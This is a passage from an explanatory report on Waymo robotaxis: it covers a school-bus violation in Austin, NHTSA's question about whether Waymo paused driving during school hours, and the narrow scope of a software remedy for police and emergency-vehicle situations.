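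Austin's school district asked Waymo for a similar restriction, which would keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had fixed the problem. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA's defects office, Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it had stopped driving during those hours or planned to. The violation on 12 January happened at about 7:55 a.m., so at least one car was still driving during those hours. Waymo believed by then that its update had worked, but pausing until it had counted a few thousand successful encounters would have been a more careful way to find out.

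People also tend to apply a correction more broadly than software does. A driver whom police had stopped for ignoring them at roadworks would hardly need to be told separately to obey them elsewhere. The June remedy improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. According to Freedom Bunker, police on Interstate 280 were holding back traffic so that somebody could clear debris, so that part of the remedy may not have applied.
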